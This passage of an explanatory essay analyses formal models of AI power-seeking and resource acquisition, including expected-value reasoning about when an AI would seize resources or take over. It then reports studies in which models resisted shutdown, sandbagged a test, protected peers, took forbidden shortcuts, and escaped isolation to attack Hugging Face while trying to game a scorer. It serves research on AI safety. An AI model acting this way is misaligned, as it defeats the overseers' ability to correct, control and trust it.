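- Behind the second door are three buttons, each leading to one of several equally likely worlds, all different.

The second door offers more choices, but it also leaves more to chance.

| Possible worlds per button behind the second door | Probability that Sia takes the second door |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 44% |
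| very many | close to 25% |

In the last row, every button behind the second door is worth about the average. Sia then goes through that door only if both worlds behind the first door are below average, which happens with probability one in four.

Wanting more choices also differs from wanting to survive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives and any rounds remain, she gets the same choice again. With only one round, she is equally likely to play or take the safe option. With up to two rounds, the probability that she plays at least once is 64%. The assumptions give us no reason to expect that Sia values her life, since a world where she dies early is as likely to suit her as any other. Playing would seem absurd only if she did value it.

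### Why Sia may not gather resources

Money would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take time and might fail. If Sia wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. Gallow argues that calling these drawbacks trivial for a superintelligence already assumes something about Sia's desires, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want.

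In any pair of plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, so a plan that starts with gathering money has no advantage over any particular rival. In the comments on Gallow's 2023 draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow added that such plans may be more numerous but also less predictable, and that it was hard to tell which bias would be stronger. The example of the two doors shows that either can be. A commenter replied that comparing plans in pairs doesn't show how likely the best plan is to start with such a step. Suppose Sia has 100 plans, 90 of which start with gathering money. If all 100 leave the same amount to chance, there is a 90% chance that the best one starts that way, even though every pair is evenly matched.

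Other commenters thought that Sia would value similar worlds similarly, contrary to the third condition. Suppose a dial is set to 10, and Sia can leave it there or move it by 1 in either direction. With a better tool, she could move it by 10 instead. If her values for all these worlds are independent, the tool doesn't help, since she has three settings to choose from either way. But if nearby settings are worth about the same to her and she doesn't care about the tool itself, moving the dial by 1 gains her almost nothing. She then wants the tool whenever she prefers 0 or 20 to 10, which is two thirds of the time. So the absence of a bias towards resources depends partly on an assumption under which the ability to make bigger changes has no value.

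Thorstad's point that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options also comes from Gallow. The reason is that other agents who deliberate tend to force decisions on Sia. A future without people might be easier to predict, but a plan to bring it about could depend on how people responded, which might be very hard to predict.

The point about fewer decisions is weaker than it looks. In Gallow's model, every extra choice is valuable because it leads to worlds with independent values. But a soup the diner would never order added no value to her menu. If most of the decisions people force on Sia are like the soup, she would lose little without them.

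### Following a plan or choosing afresh

Sia's choices can also depend on whether she sticks to her plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. He would most like to hear them untied and then sail home, but he predicts that their song would make him stay on their island forever. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will do later and plans around it, so a sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast. A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan at the start and follows it, even if another action looks better when the time comes. If Ulysses could do that, he would listen untied and then sail home.

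Gallow gives an example where the difference is worth 90 paperclips to Sia, who wants only paperclips. She can first hand over 90 paperclips or keep them, and later hand over 1 or keep it. Someone has already analysed her program and predicted, without error, whether she will hand over the single paperclip. If the prediction was that she would, she has received 100 paperclips. She will learn the prediction before her second choice unless she hands over the 90.

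Gallow assumes that Sia chooses whichever act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. Once she knows the prediction, she gains nothing by giving up the last paperclip, so she would keep it. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that this would leave her with nothing. So she gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, gives up 1 more because doing so is a sign that the prediction was favourable, and ends up with 9. If she is resolute, she keeps the 90, gives up the 1 as planned and ends up with 99. A sophisticated Sia who could bind her future self would do the same.

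Where nobody predicts Sia's behaviour and her desires stay fixed, both methods lead to the same choices. (Gallow expects a sophisticated Sia to be more cautious at roulette than a resolute one, but if both maximise expected utility with the same desires, they choose alike.)

A resolute chooser needs a plan for every choice she may face, but the phone buyer example showed that someone unaware of some options can't always write one. Together with the theory of resolute choice, this suggests that Sia can be resolute only about events she can describe. This is an inference from two literatures and hasn't been proved in either. Macé and colleagues come closest to it. They suggest that an agent whose old plan has stopped giving guidance either reconsider it in light of what she now knows or follow the available policy most like it.

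Suppose Sia knows the first three prizes in the waiting game and suspects that the fourth and last is something she has never heard of. She can plan to wait for it, but to compare that plan with the others she has to put a value on the unknown prize. If she values it at the average, she waits on the first day with a probability of 71%, halfway between the 67% for a game with three known prizes and the 75% for one with four. If she thinks the unknown prize is bound to be terrible, the probability stays at 67%.

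On the last day of that game Sia has nothing left to decide. If two unknown prizes were waiting, she couldn't resolve today which to take. She would have to plan to choose when she sees them, and would then be choosing afresh, like a sophisticated Sia. She could avoid this by committing to a known prize, but she would give up the discovery. Gallow's third bias is also harder to measure here, because nobody can count the plans that Sia can't yet write.

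### Power as a range of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney responds to Gallow and Thorstad and finds more truth than they do in the idea that agents tend to seek power. The paper uses decision trees with finitely many steps and outcomes. The agent chooses the branch at some points, and chance determines it at others. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. The paper defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries.

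Tarsney's *random agent* maximises expected utility, but we know very little about its utilities. Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a pattern of utilities is, we can't rule out any range of patterns, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

Suppose such an agent must choose between two branches, and we rank one above the other on some measure. The measure is

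- *weakly convergent* if the agent is always at least as likely to take the higher-ranked branch,
- *strictly convergent* if it is always more likely to take it, and
- *absolutely convergent* if it takes it with probability 1.

Tarsney proposes four definitions of having more power:

| The first branch gives more power if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| it offers every lottery that the second offers, and others too | strict |
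| it extends the range of the second in every direction | absolute |
| it meets the first definition once we swap some outcomes on the second branch | weak |
| it meets the second definition once we swap some outcomes on the second branch | strict |

One example of a ranked pair has three outcomes. On the passive branch, each has a probability of 1/3. On the active branch, the agent can raise any one of them to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. If it chooses which one to raise at random, it can reproduce the passive lottery, and by adjusting the odds of that choice it can shift the probabilities a little in any direction. The active branch therefore gives more power by the second definition, and every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes will take it.

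If the machine's utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, the active branch is worth 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 and the passive one 0.5. To get onto the active branch, it would accept any risk of the worst outcome below 2/7, or about 29%.

Survival fits the first definition if an agent that stays alive can get the same lottery as a destroyed one by doing nothing, because it then loses nothing by surviving. Tarsney admits that this assumption involves some idealisation. Gallow instead treats being dead and being alive but idle as different worlds, and Sia may prefer either.

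More information never shrinks the range either, since the agent can ignore it. The case for resources is weaker, because it assumes they help with any goal. Tarsney also notes that most real choices close something off, so the first two definitions will rarely apply exactly.

### A pair that power cannot rank

In another case, there are four outcomes and two branches that give the agent different kinds of control. On the first branch, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. On the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The better branch depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes.

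| Branch | Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule one out | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one to 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which branch a random agent is more likely to take without knowing how common each type is. Tarsney uses pairs like this to prove that no measure can rank every pair of branches and still be even weakly convergent, if ranking one branch strictly higher has to mean that the agent is more likely to take it.

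Gallow's assumptions give a definite probability for this pair, but they make both types equally common, so they don't help us predict the choice. The agent should rule out an outcome when its two middle utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest together. If the utilities are independent and symmetric around the same average, that happens half the time.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

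*Absolute power* is the ability to make any outcome certain. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so no agent can do better in terms of outcomes. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would be almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change their value only slightly.

Suppose a third branch let the agent give any one of the four outcomes a probability of 97%, with 1% for each of the others. The hard-to-please agent would get 0.97 instead of 0.5. The easy-to-please agent would get 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it could get by ruling out the bad outcome. The third branch is therefore much better for one type and only slightly worse than the best alternative for the other, whereas we could predict nothing with only the first two branches.

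This prediction depends on how much utility the agent loses by taking power and how well it could do without it. If taking control reduced utility by 0.1, the hard-to-please agent would still want it, but the easy-to-please agent would clearly be better off with its veto. Tarsney expects convergence to be less informative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't control everything and seeking power is risky. Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is small and failure would greatly reduce its utility.

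As with POWER in the maze, one person can have power in this sense without anyone else losing out. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza, but they couldn't all have that power if they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way.

Both models assume that the agent knows all its options. Gallow gives Sia a fixed set of acts and a finite set of worlds, and Tarsney's agent chooses between finite trees whose branches it can evaluate. An agent that is unaware of some branches will choose using the tree it has in mind, so a ranking based on the full tree may not predict its choice. If it only suspects there are more branches, it may not know which choice leads to them.

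Survival and destruction are easier to rank than most pairs of alternatives. If staying alive already offers every lottery that destruction does, finding more options later can't make destruction the better choice, because only a surviving agent can find them. For most other choices, including whether to gather resources, undiscovered options could make either alternative better.

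## A traveller who carries spare money: from robust plans to control of resources

Money and energy might still be special, because an agent can put them to uses it hasn't thought of yet. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, imagine two people taking a bus to the airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, she can still get there and the other traveller can't. The money helps only by letting her change her plan, so it makes no difference if the bus runs.

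Levinstein and Rushing count this as one of three things that people mean by power:

| Notion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resource control | being able to allocate or withhold things that people need, including other people's work | the President of the United States |
| Goal robust power | being well placed to reach one's own goal whatever happens | a chess player who holds the centre of the board |
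| Goal agnostic power | being likely to reach one's goal, in the eyes of an observer who doesn't know what it is | someone who stays alive |

The formal definition of power in the maze belongs in the last row. People who fear an AI takeover are worried about resource control, but the argument for keeping options open is about goal robust power. Levinstein and Rushing think an advanced AI system would predictably seek goal robust power, but find it much less clear that it would seek resource control.

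One kind of power can interfere with another. A president controls many resources, but holding the office would hinder someone who wants to play professional baseball or avoid the press. Most people would accept an easy 10 million dollars, but many of them would turn down the presidency.

### Cash or a train ticket

The traveller could prepare for a bus breakdown by buying a train ticket in advance instead of carrying cash. Suppose the ticket costs as much as a taxi and always gets her to the airport when the bus breaks down, which happens on 10% of days. The ticket doesn't help with any other mishap. Cash gets her there in only 90% of breakdowns, because taxis are sometimes scarce, but also in 60% of the mishaps she hasn't thought of.

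If breakdowns were the only risk, she should buy the ticket. But if u is the chance of a mishap she hasn't thought of, the ticket saves her trip with probability 0.1 and cash with probability 0.09 + 0.6u, so cash is better when u is above 1/60. She can carry cash without naming what she will buy with it, whereas the phone buyer couldn't write a plan that named an unknown phone.

The 60% is a guess based on past surprises, and money won't help if the airport closes. Levinstein and Rushing also point out that buses and taxis both depend on traffic, while trains depend on the track, so a taxi is a poor backup for a bus in a traffic jam.

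Cash is useful for so many purposes only because other people sell things. The traveller doesn't need to think of every way to reach the airport if someone else has thought of one and will sell it to her. The usefulness of energy and computing power depends less on other people, but an agent has to know what to do with them.

### How large a reserve

If an agent could acquire extra resources without giving anything up or changing anything else, having them could not leave it worse off, just as a longer menu could not leave the diner worse off. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that acquiring resources takes time, may change the agent's surroundings and may provoke other people to respond. How much the agent should acquire depends on these drawbacks.

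Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of facing an unforeseen need, and meeting the need would be worth 100. One unit of reserve is enough for 80% of such needs, two units for 95% and three for 99%. Each unit costs 2, and the agent has to buy before the need arises. The first unit is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16 before subtracting its cost.

| Units held | Share of needs covered | Gain from the last unit | Total gain minus cost |
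|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 95% | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.8 | 13.8 |

It should stop at two units. Even an endless stockpile would add only 1 to the value of two units, because they already cover all but 5% of an average loss of 20. A reserve used only as insurance can't be worth more than 20.

**Goals without limit.** Raising the stakes only modestly increases how much the agent should buy. If meeting the need is worth 1,000, the third unit adds 8 and the agent should buy it. If a fourth would raise coverage to 99.8%, it adds only 1.6, so the agent stops at three. The result changes if spare units are also useful when nothing goes wrong. A machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, and which can turn each unit into paperclips worth 3 to it, will keep buying at a price of 2 until nothing is left to buy. But it would do the same if it could foresee everything,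 so its unawareness doesn't explain why it keeps buying.

When units are very cheap, how many an agent buys depends on how quickly extra units cover its remaining needs. The middle column of the table below continues the example, assuming that each unit after the third covers four fifths of the needs still uncovered. In the last column, the share of needs left uncovered is 20% divided by the number of units.

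| Price per unit | Units bought if the gap closes quickly | Units bought if it closes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 8 | 200 |

An agent that can't describe its future needs can't tell which column applies to it. If it has met mostly small surprises, it may infer that a few units are enough, but a single huge surprise would require more. Unawareness itself could therefore lead an agent to keep large reserves, if holding them sacrifices little.

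**Distant horizons.** Suppose the need can arise once a year and the agent can reuse its reserve. The third unit now adds 0.8 a year, so it recovers its cost within three years. If the gap closes quickly, an agent that plans for a century should hold five units. But if each unit costs 1 a year to store, the third is never worth holding, however far ahead the agent plans. Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, notes that an AI system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. A system whose job is to make a company grow over five years would have time.

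An agent that can buy a unit after the need arises may not need a reserve, unless rivals might take the unit first. For the first unit, buying now is worth 14. Waiting is worth 0.16 × 98 = 15.68, because the agent then pays only in the 16% of cases where one unit would meet the need. But if there is more than about an 11% chance that someone else will have taken the unit by then, the agent should buy now. Thorstad adds that an agent might also take resources to stop people from using them to close off its options. However, rivals may respond to one agent's stockpile by building their own, which makes everyone's reserve more expensive.

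### From a reserve to control of what others need

Holding two units harms nobody if there is enough for everyone. Resource control is worrying because an agent might take things that people can't do without.

Levinstein and Rushing doubt that a capable planner would usually want to seize control of resources. Their example is an AI system that calculates digits of π and therefore needs computer chips. It could try to seize silicon production and chip factories. But if it works backwards from its goal, it may conclude that it needs an economy that can keep producing chips, improve their design and survive environmental damage. A system with no physical presence might also want people around to trade with.

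The best plan also depends on what an agent is good at. Someone who wants a hundred thousand followers on Twitter could become famous, pay people to follow, write scathing posts, or take over the world and force everyone to follow. Levinstein and Rushing think we can't predict which of these a clever agent would choose without knowing a lot more about the agent.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) reaches a more alarming conclusion. Its model divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent assigns its resources to regions and acts in each one. Its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent values the final state of each region separately and adds up the values. It is *indifferent* to a region if every state there is worth the same to it.

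An agent that is indifferent to the region where people live might still find a *cheap lunch* there, the paper's term for a series of actions that returns any resources it needs to start and produces more. Building solar panels, for example, takes energy, but the panels later generate more than was used to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent has enough idle resources to start such a series, adding it to a plan that was extracting nothing from the region never makes the plan worse. If the best plan elsewhere needs the extra resources, the agent will take them. It will trade with people only as long as trading brings in more than taking.

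An agent that cares about people's region may still take materials from it. If the region is worth 5 to the agent as it is, and its materials would add 8 elsewhere, the agent will use the materials.

These results depend heavily on how the model treats resources. In the model, resources can only increase the agent's freedom of action, and regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources. The agent also picks the best of all feasible plans, so it overlooks nothing. Its reason for taking everything useful therefore has nothing to do with surprises. The π-calculating machine is a good objection if the economy produces more chips when people run it, but a weak one if the machine could run the factories better alone.

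The choice between trading and taking also depends on what happens if taking fails. Carlsmith asks how satisfied the system would be with its best peaceful option, how much it would gain from success, how bad failure would be, and how much it would mind the steps required. An employee who considers hacking the company's payment system faces a similar choice.

Suppose trading is worth 80 to the machine, successful seizure 100 and failed seizure 0. It should attempt seizure only if its chance of success is above 80%. If it dislikes the necessary deception enough to subtract 10 from the value of seizure, whether or not it succeeds, the chance has to be above 90%. If trading is worth only 1 and the machine doesn't mind the deception, a chance above 1% is enough.

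Carlsmith thinks much of the classic argument for AI takeover assumes a system that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such a system need not worry about failure and can probably find a method it doesn't mind, so it would choose takeover even for a slight advantage over the peaceful option. Carlsmith finds this disturbingly plausible if AI improves very fast, but far from certain, because slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could help people guard against the first superintelligent one. Those weaker systems might also join the takeover, which would leave people just as vulnerable.

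Levinstein and Rushing accept that takeover would sometimes be attractive to an AI system. The system might see people, or another AI they could build, as a threat to its survival. It might need huge amounts of a raw material that people also need, or it might kill people as a side effect, as people kill animals when they develop land. Levinstein and Rushing's personal estimate, which doesn't come from a model, is a 25% chance that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* remarks of a similar estimate that even a rough probability can be enough to worry about.

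### What seizing resources closes off

An agent that wants to keep its options open has some reason not to seize anything. If it trades with people today, it may still be able to use force next year, but once it has used force, people are unlikely to trust it again.

Suppose seizing is worth 60 to the machine, while trading will turn out to be worth 100 with probability 0.3 and 20 otherwise. The machine will find out which before it has to choose again. Trading is worth 44 on average, so if the machine could not learn more, it should seize. If it waits, it can trade if trading turns out to be worth 100 and seize otherwise, which is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72 on average. It should therefore wait, for the same reason the planner in the valley did.

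Waiting is also risky for the machine, because people may switch it off or protect their resources better. If the machine loses the chance to seize the resources with probability v, waiting is worth 72 − 28v, so it should seize them at once if v is above 3/7. Threatening to shut the machine down soon could therefore make it act sooner, whereas guarding the resources well from the start reduces what it can gain by seizing them.

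Resistance can also cancel the benefit of a larger reserve. A traveller is safer carrying cash for a taxi, but probably not if they stole it from other passengers. In the earlier example, the third unit added 0.8. Even if taking that unit had no other downside, the agent should not take it if doing so created more than a 0.8% chance of a hostile response that caused a loss of 100.

People are also a source of options. The summer programmer would have learned about Haskell from his mother, and the traveller relies on taxi firms she has never heard of. Suppose a machine could gain extra resources worth 10 a year by controlling people, but people left to themselves would discover things worth 15 a year to it. Then it should leave them alone. If its own research could replace two thirds of those discoveries, taking control would gain it 10 and lose it only 5, so it should take control if nothing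 else counted against it. This reason to leave people alone therefore weakens as machines become better at research. It may also protect only the people who make discoveries, and only while the machine expects to benefit from them.

Gallow found that random desires give no general reason to gather resources. This doesn't settle these cases, because we have assumed the resources are useful and asked what must be given up to have them.

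### Whose options

A machine can also reduce people's options when it acts only on someone else's behalf. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that reserves scarce meeting rooms to keep a manager's calendar flexible, which leaves the rest of the team with fewer times to meet.

They measure a person's influence by *empowerment*, the amount of information that her actions carry about what happens a few steps later. If she is equally likely to go left or right, her actions carry one bit of information when the two directions lead to different places and none when they lead to the same place. An assistant *disempowers* a bystander if the bystander's empowerment over time is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

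In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a user and a bystander move around a small grid towards goals, and a new goal appears whenever one of them reaches the old one. An assistant can move boxes that block their way. The researchers trained it to increase the user's empowerment and then measured the bystander's. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on what the assistant could do and how it was trained. A more capable assistant didn't always do more damage, which suggests that a better objective could avoid some of it. Unlike real colleagues who find all the meeting rooms taken, the simulated people never changed their behaviour in response.

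So "keep options open" is incomplete advice until someone says whose options. A design called *attainable utility preservation* protects the designers' option of changing a machine's goal, and does so by limiting changes in what the machine itself can do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, wanted a factory robot with a badly specified goal not to cause damage that would make a later correction useless. They give it a set of extra goals, which can be random, and subtract a penalty from its ordinary reward:

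adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, do nothing).

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s. Qᵢ is how well the robot could do at extra goal i from then on, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bars make the penalty the same for gains in ability as for equal losses.

Suppose the robot has two extra goals and could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Picking up a spare tool would raise both scores to 13, so the penalty is λ × 6/20. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, this is about 0.2. Breaking a tool and lowering both scores to 7 incurs the same penalty. The robot will pick up the spare tool only if it expects at least 0.2 in extra reward from it.

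The robot is penalized for gains in ability, as well as losses, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the robot being switched off, hiding in the factory would increase its ability to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from hiding.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. The robot had to avoid pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt to break, and interfering with a moving pallet. An ordinary learner got the best outcome in two worlds, and the full method got it in all five. Two other versions of the method disabled the off-switch but passed the other four tests. One penalised only losses. The other disabled the switch because it looked only one step ahead, and shutdown came later than that.

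This design conflicts with the case for carrying a reserve. Spare cash would make the traveller better able to pursue many goals, and the penalty discourages such gains. A robot built this way may be less prepared for surprises, which its designers accept so that they can correct it. Yang and colleagues point out that because the design measures the robot's own abilities, it can miss someone else's loss of influence. For example, a bystander may still be able to enter a room but no longer control whether she does, because another person has to open the door for her.

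### When the two arguments agree

The argument from unawareness and Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis both support holding a modest reserve if the resource has many uses, the agent can't count on getting it later, and it costs less than it is expected to add. They support taking control of what people need only under stronger conditions:

- The agent gains a lot from amounts far beyond an ordinary reserve, either because its goal has no limit or because it has reason to expect enormous surprises.
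- Taking control is likely enough to succeed, and failure is not too costly.
- People's trade and discoveries are worth less to the agent than what it would take from them.
- It doesn't care enough about people, or about how it gets its way, to be put off.

When some of these conditions fail, the two arguments can lead to different choices:

| Agent | What unawareness gives it reason to do | What its known goal gives it reason to do |
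|---|---|---|
| Foresees everything and wants unlimited paperclips | nothing | acquire whatever pays for itself |
| Wants 32 paperclips and expects surprises | keep a small reserve | acquire enough for 32 paperclips |
| Wants unlimited paperclips and expects people to discover better methods | leave people free to make discoveries | acquire resources, as far as this doesn't stop the discoveries |

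The agent in the last row has to weigh measurable resources against discoveries it can't describe. It can estimate how useful people's discoveries have been so far, but if it is rapidly becoming a better researcher than they are, that record may be a poor guide to how much it still needs them.

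## AI agents under test: do they gather options and resources?

Researchers have also observed what AI agents do when they could resist being switched off, take resources or break a rule to finish a job. Some agents do all of these things. But as *Model Incrimination* points out, behaviour alone doesn't establish a motive, because a worrying action may come from mere confusion. At least four explanations are possible:

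| Explanation | Why the agent keeps or takes something | What should change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the assigned task | It needs the thing for its present job | letting it finish first, or making the thing useless for the job |
| Ambiguous instructions | It can't tell which instruction has priority | stating the priority clearly |
| Habits from training | It repeats what training rewarded, or what people do in the texts it learned from | different training |
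| General preparation | It expects needs that it can't yet describe | making surprises more or less frequent |

Only general preparation matches the argument from unawareness. The explanations can also combine, since training may give an agent a habit of finishing tasks, and that habit has the most effect when the agent's instructions are unclear.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown experiment. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

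An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate at which models resisted it to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction added that Grok 4 should shut down even if this interrupted its task, the rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the experiment in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared once the instructions also explained how the models should shut themselves down. It didn't return when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. In another version, Rajamanoharan and Nanda kept the original instructions but asked for shutdown only after the models had handed in their answers, and all three models complied every time.

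That last result is the best evidence that the models weren't trying to stay on for unknown future needs. If they had been, they would have had about as much reason to resist shutdown after the test as during it. They seem to have resisted because they still had problems to solve and didn't know which instruction took priority.

The effect of clearer instructions is harder to interpret. A model may infer that staying on would help it and still obey an explicit order to shut down, so its obedience doesn't show that it failed to infer this. Ambiguity also doesn't seem enough to explain why Grok 4 kept resisting after an instruction that most people would find clear. It may follow such instructions poorly or have a strong tendency to finish tasks it has started.

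*How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which models seemed to protect their own future. In the test, a model reads a document saying that if it scores above 50% in arithmetic, its developers will not deploy it and will make it unlearn things. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its reasoning often included the conclusion that the user wanted a low score. In two revised versions that clarified what the user wanted, the share of low scores fell to 6.5% and 4.2%.

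Kroiz and colleagues conclude that confusion explains the original result. But one revision included an instruction to ignore the section about consequences, and the other included a statement that models would not see that section. The changes may therefore have reduced the incentive as well as the confusion.

Completing a task can't explain every case. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 acted to protect another model from shutdown, although nobody had given them that goal. Fortune (2026) reports a suggestion that the models may have learned this in training from human texts, in which people protect those they care about. An agent might also protect another because it expects to need its help later, but to test this, researchers would have to vary how useful the other model could be.

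### Shortcuts at work

Earlier tests of instrumental goals, such as InstrumentalEval (2025), often covered a narrow range of behaviour or put models under unusual pressure. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) instead tested ten models on seven ordinary office tasks. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can scale the service down and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without approval. Other tasks offer shortcuts such as disabling a shutdown control or leaving hidden notes for later sessions.

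Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table shows six of the conditions, with 210 runs each.

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, and the official route works | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| The policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Permitted and useful for the task | 17 |
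| Permitted but useless for the task | 1 |
| Forbidden, and the official route is blocked | 37 |

The difference between 17 and 1 supports the explanation that the agents took the shortcut to complete the task. They had permission in both conditions, but rarely took the shortcut when it didn't help with the job. Ambiguity also has some effect, since a vague policy raised the number from 4 to 14.

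The results give little support to the idea that the agents were preparing for unknown needs. An agent doing so might have taken permitted resources that its current task didn't require. However, the tasks were short, so the agents had little reason to expect that a reserve would help later. The hidden notes were the closest thing to such a reserve, but they were rare. The task involving them and three other tasks together produced only 13 of the 86 cases.

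The agents' records also link most shortcuts to the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed 83 of the cases as attempts to complete it, and in 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first. When that route was blocked in the cloud task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In a follow-up with two Gemini models, agents took a shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Either giving them an approved way to report the obstacle or reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4.

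Still, models facing the same incentives behaved very differently. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took a shortcut in about 17% of their runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. No other model exceeded 6.5%. Training is the most likely source of these differences, so the usefulness of a shortcut explains at most part of the behaviour.

*Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), tried to measure several influences at once. It independently varied 12 features of 11 simulated settings and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six features were strategic, meaning they affected whether breaking the rules would serve the AI's aims. These included a threat to replace the AI and whether its action could succeed. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text and instructions to act independently.

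Strategic and non-strategic features predicted rule-breaking about equally well, but this result depends on which features count as strategic. Instructions not to act against people's wishes were among the strongest influences. Järviniemi and colleagues classed them as non-strategic, although an agent may have good reasons to follow them. More capable models weren't more strategic overall, though they seemed more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's.

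### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

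Each agent had to break into a target program using one particular flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

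| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of these agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. An agent's stated reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour.

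Most of this behavior fits the assigned task, or at least the wish to get a passing score on it. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to make the scorer pass them anyway. They believed the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI used no such check, and the agents had already worked out answers that would have passed, so the information they wanted from Hugging Face would have been worth much less to them than they thought.

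Ambiguity in the instructions explains little of the agents' behaviour. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the assigned flaw, and agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One agent acknowledged this but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

Habits from training probably influenced how the agents behaved. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, and many took on a role without much thought about whether it would help with their own task.

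This incident also comes closer to general preparation than any of the other cases. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help, and hoped to find something interesting to share. One thought that acquiring general capabilities could be useful to the other agents. They may have been collecting access without yet knowing what they would use it for.

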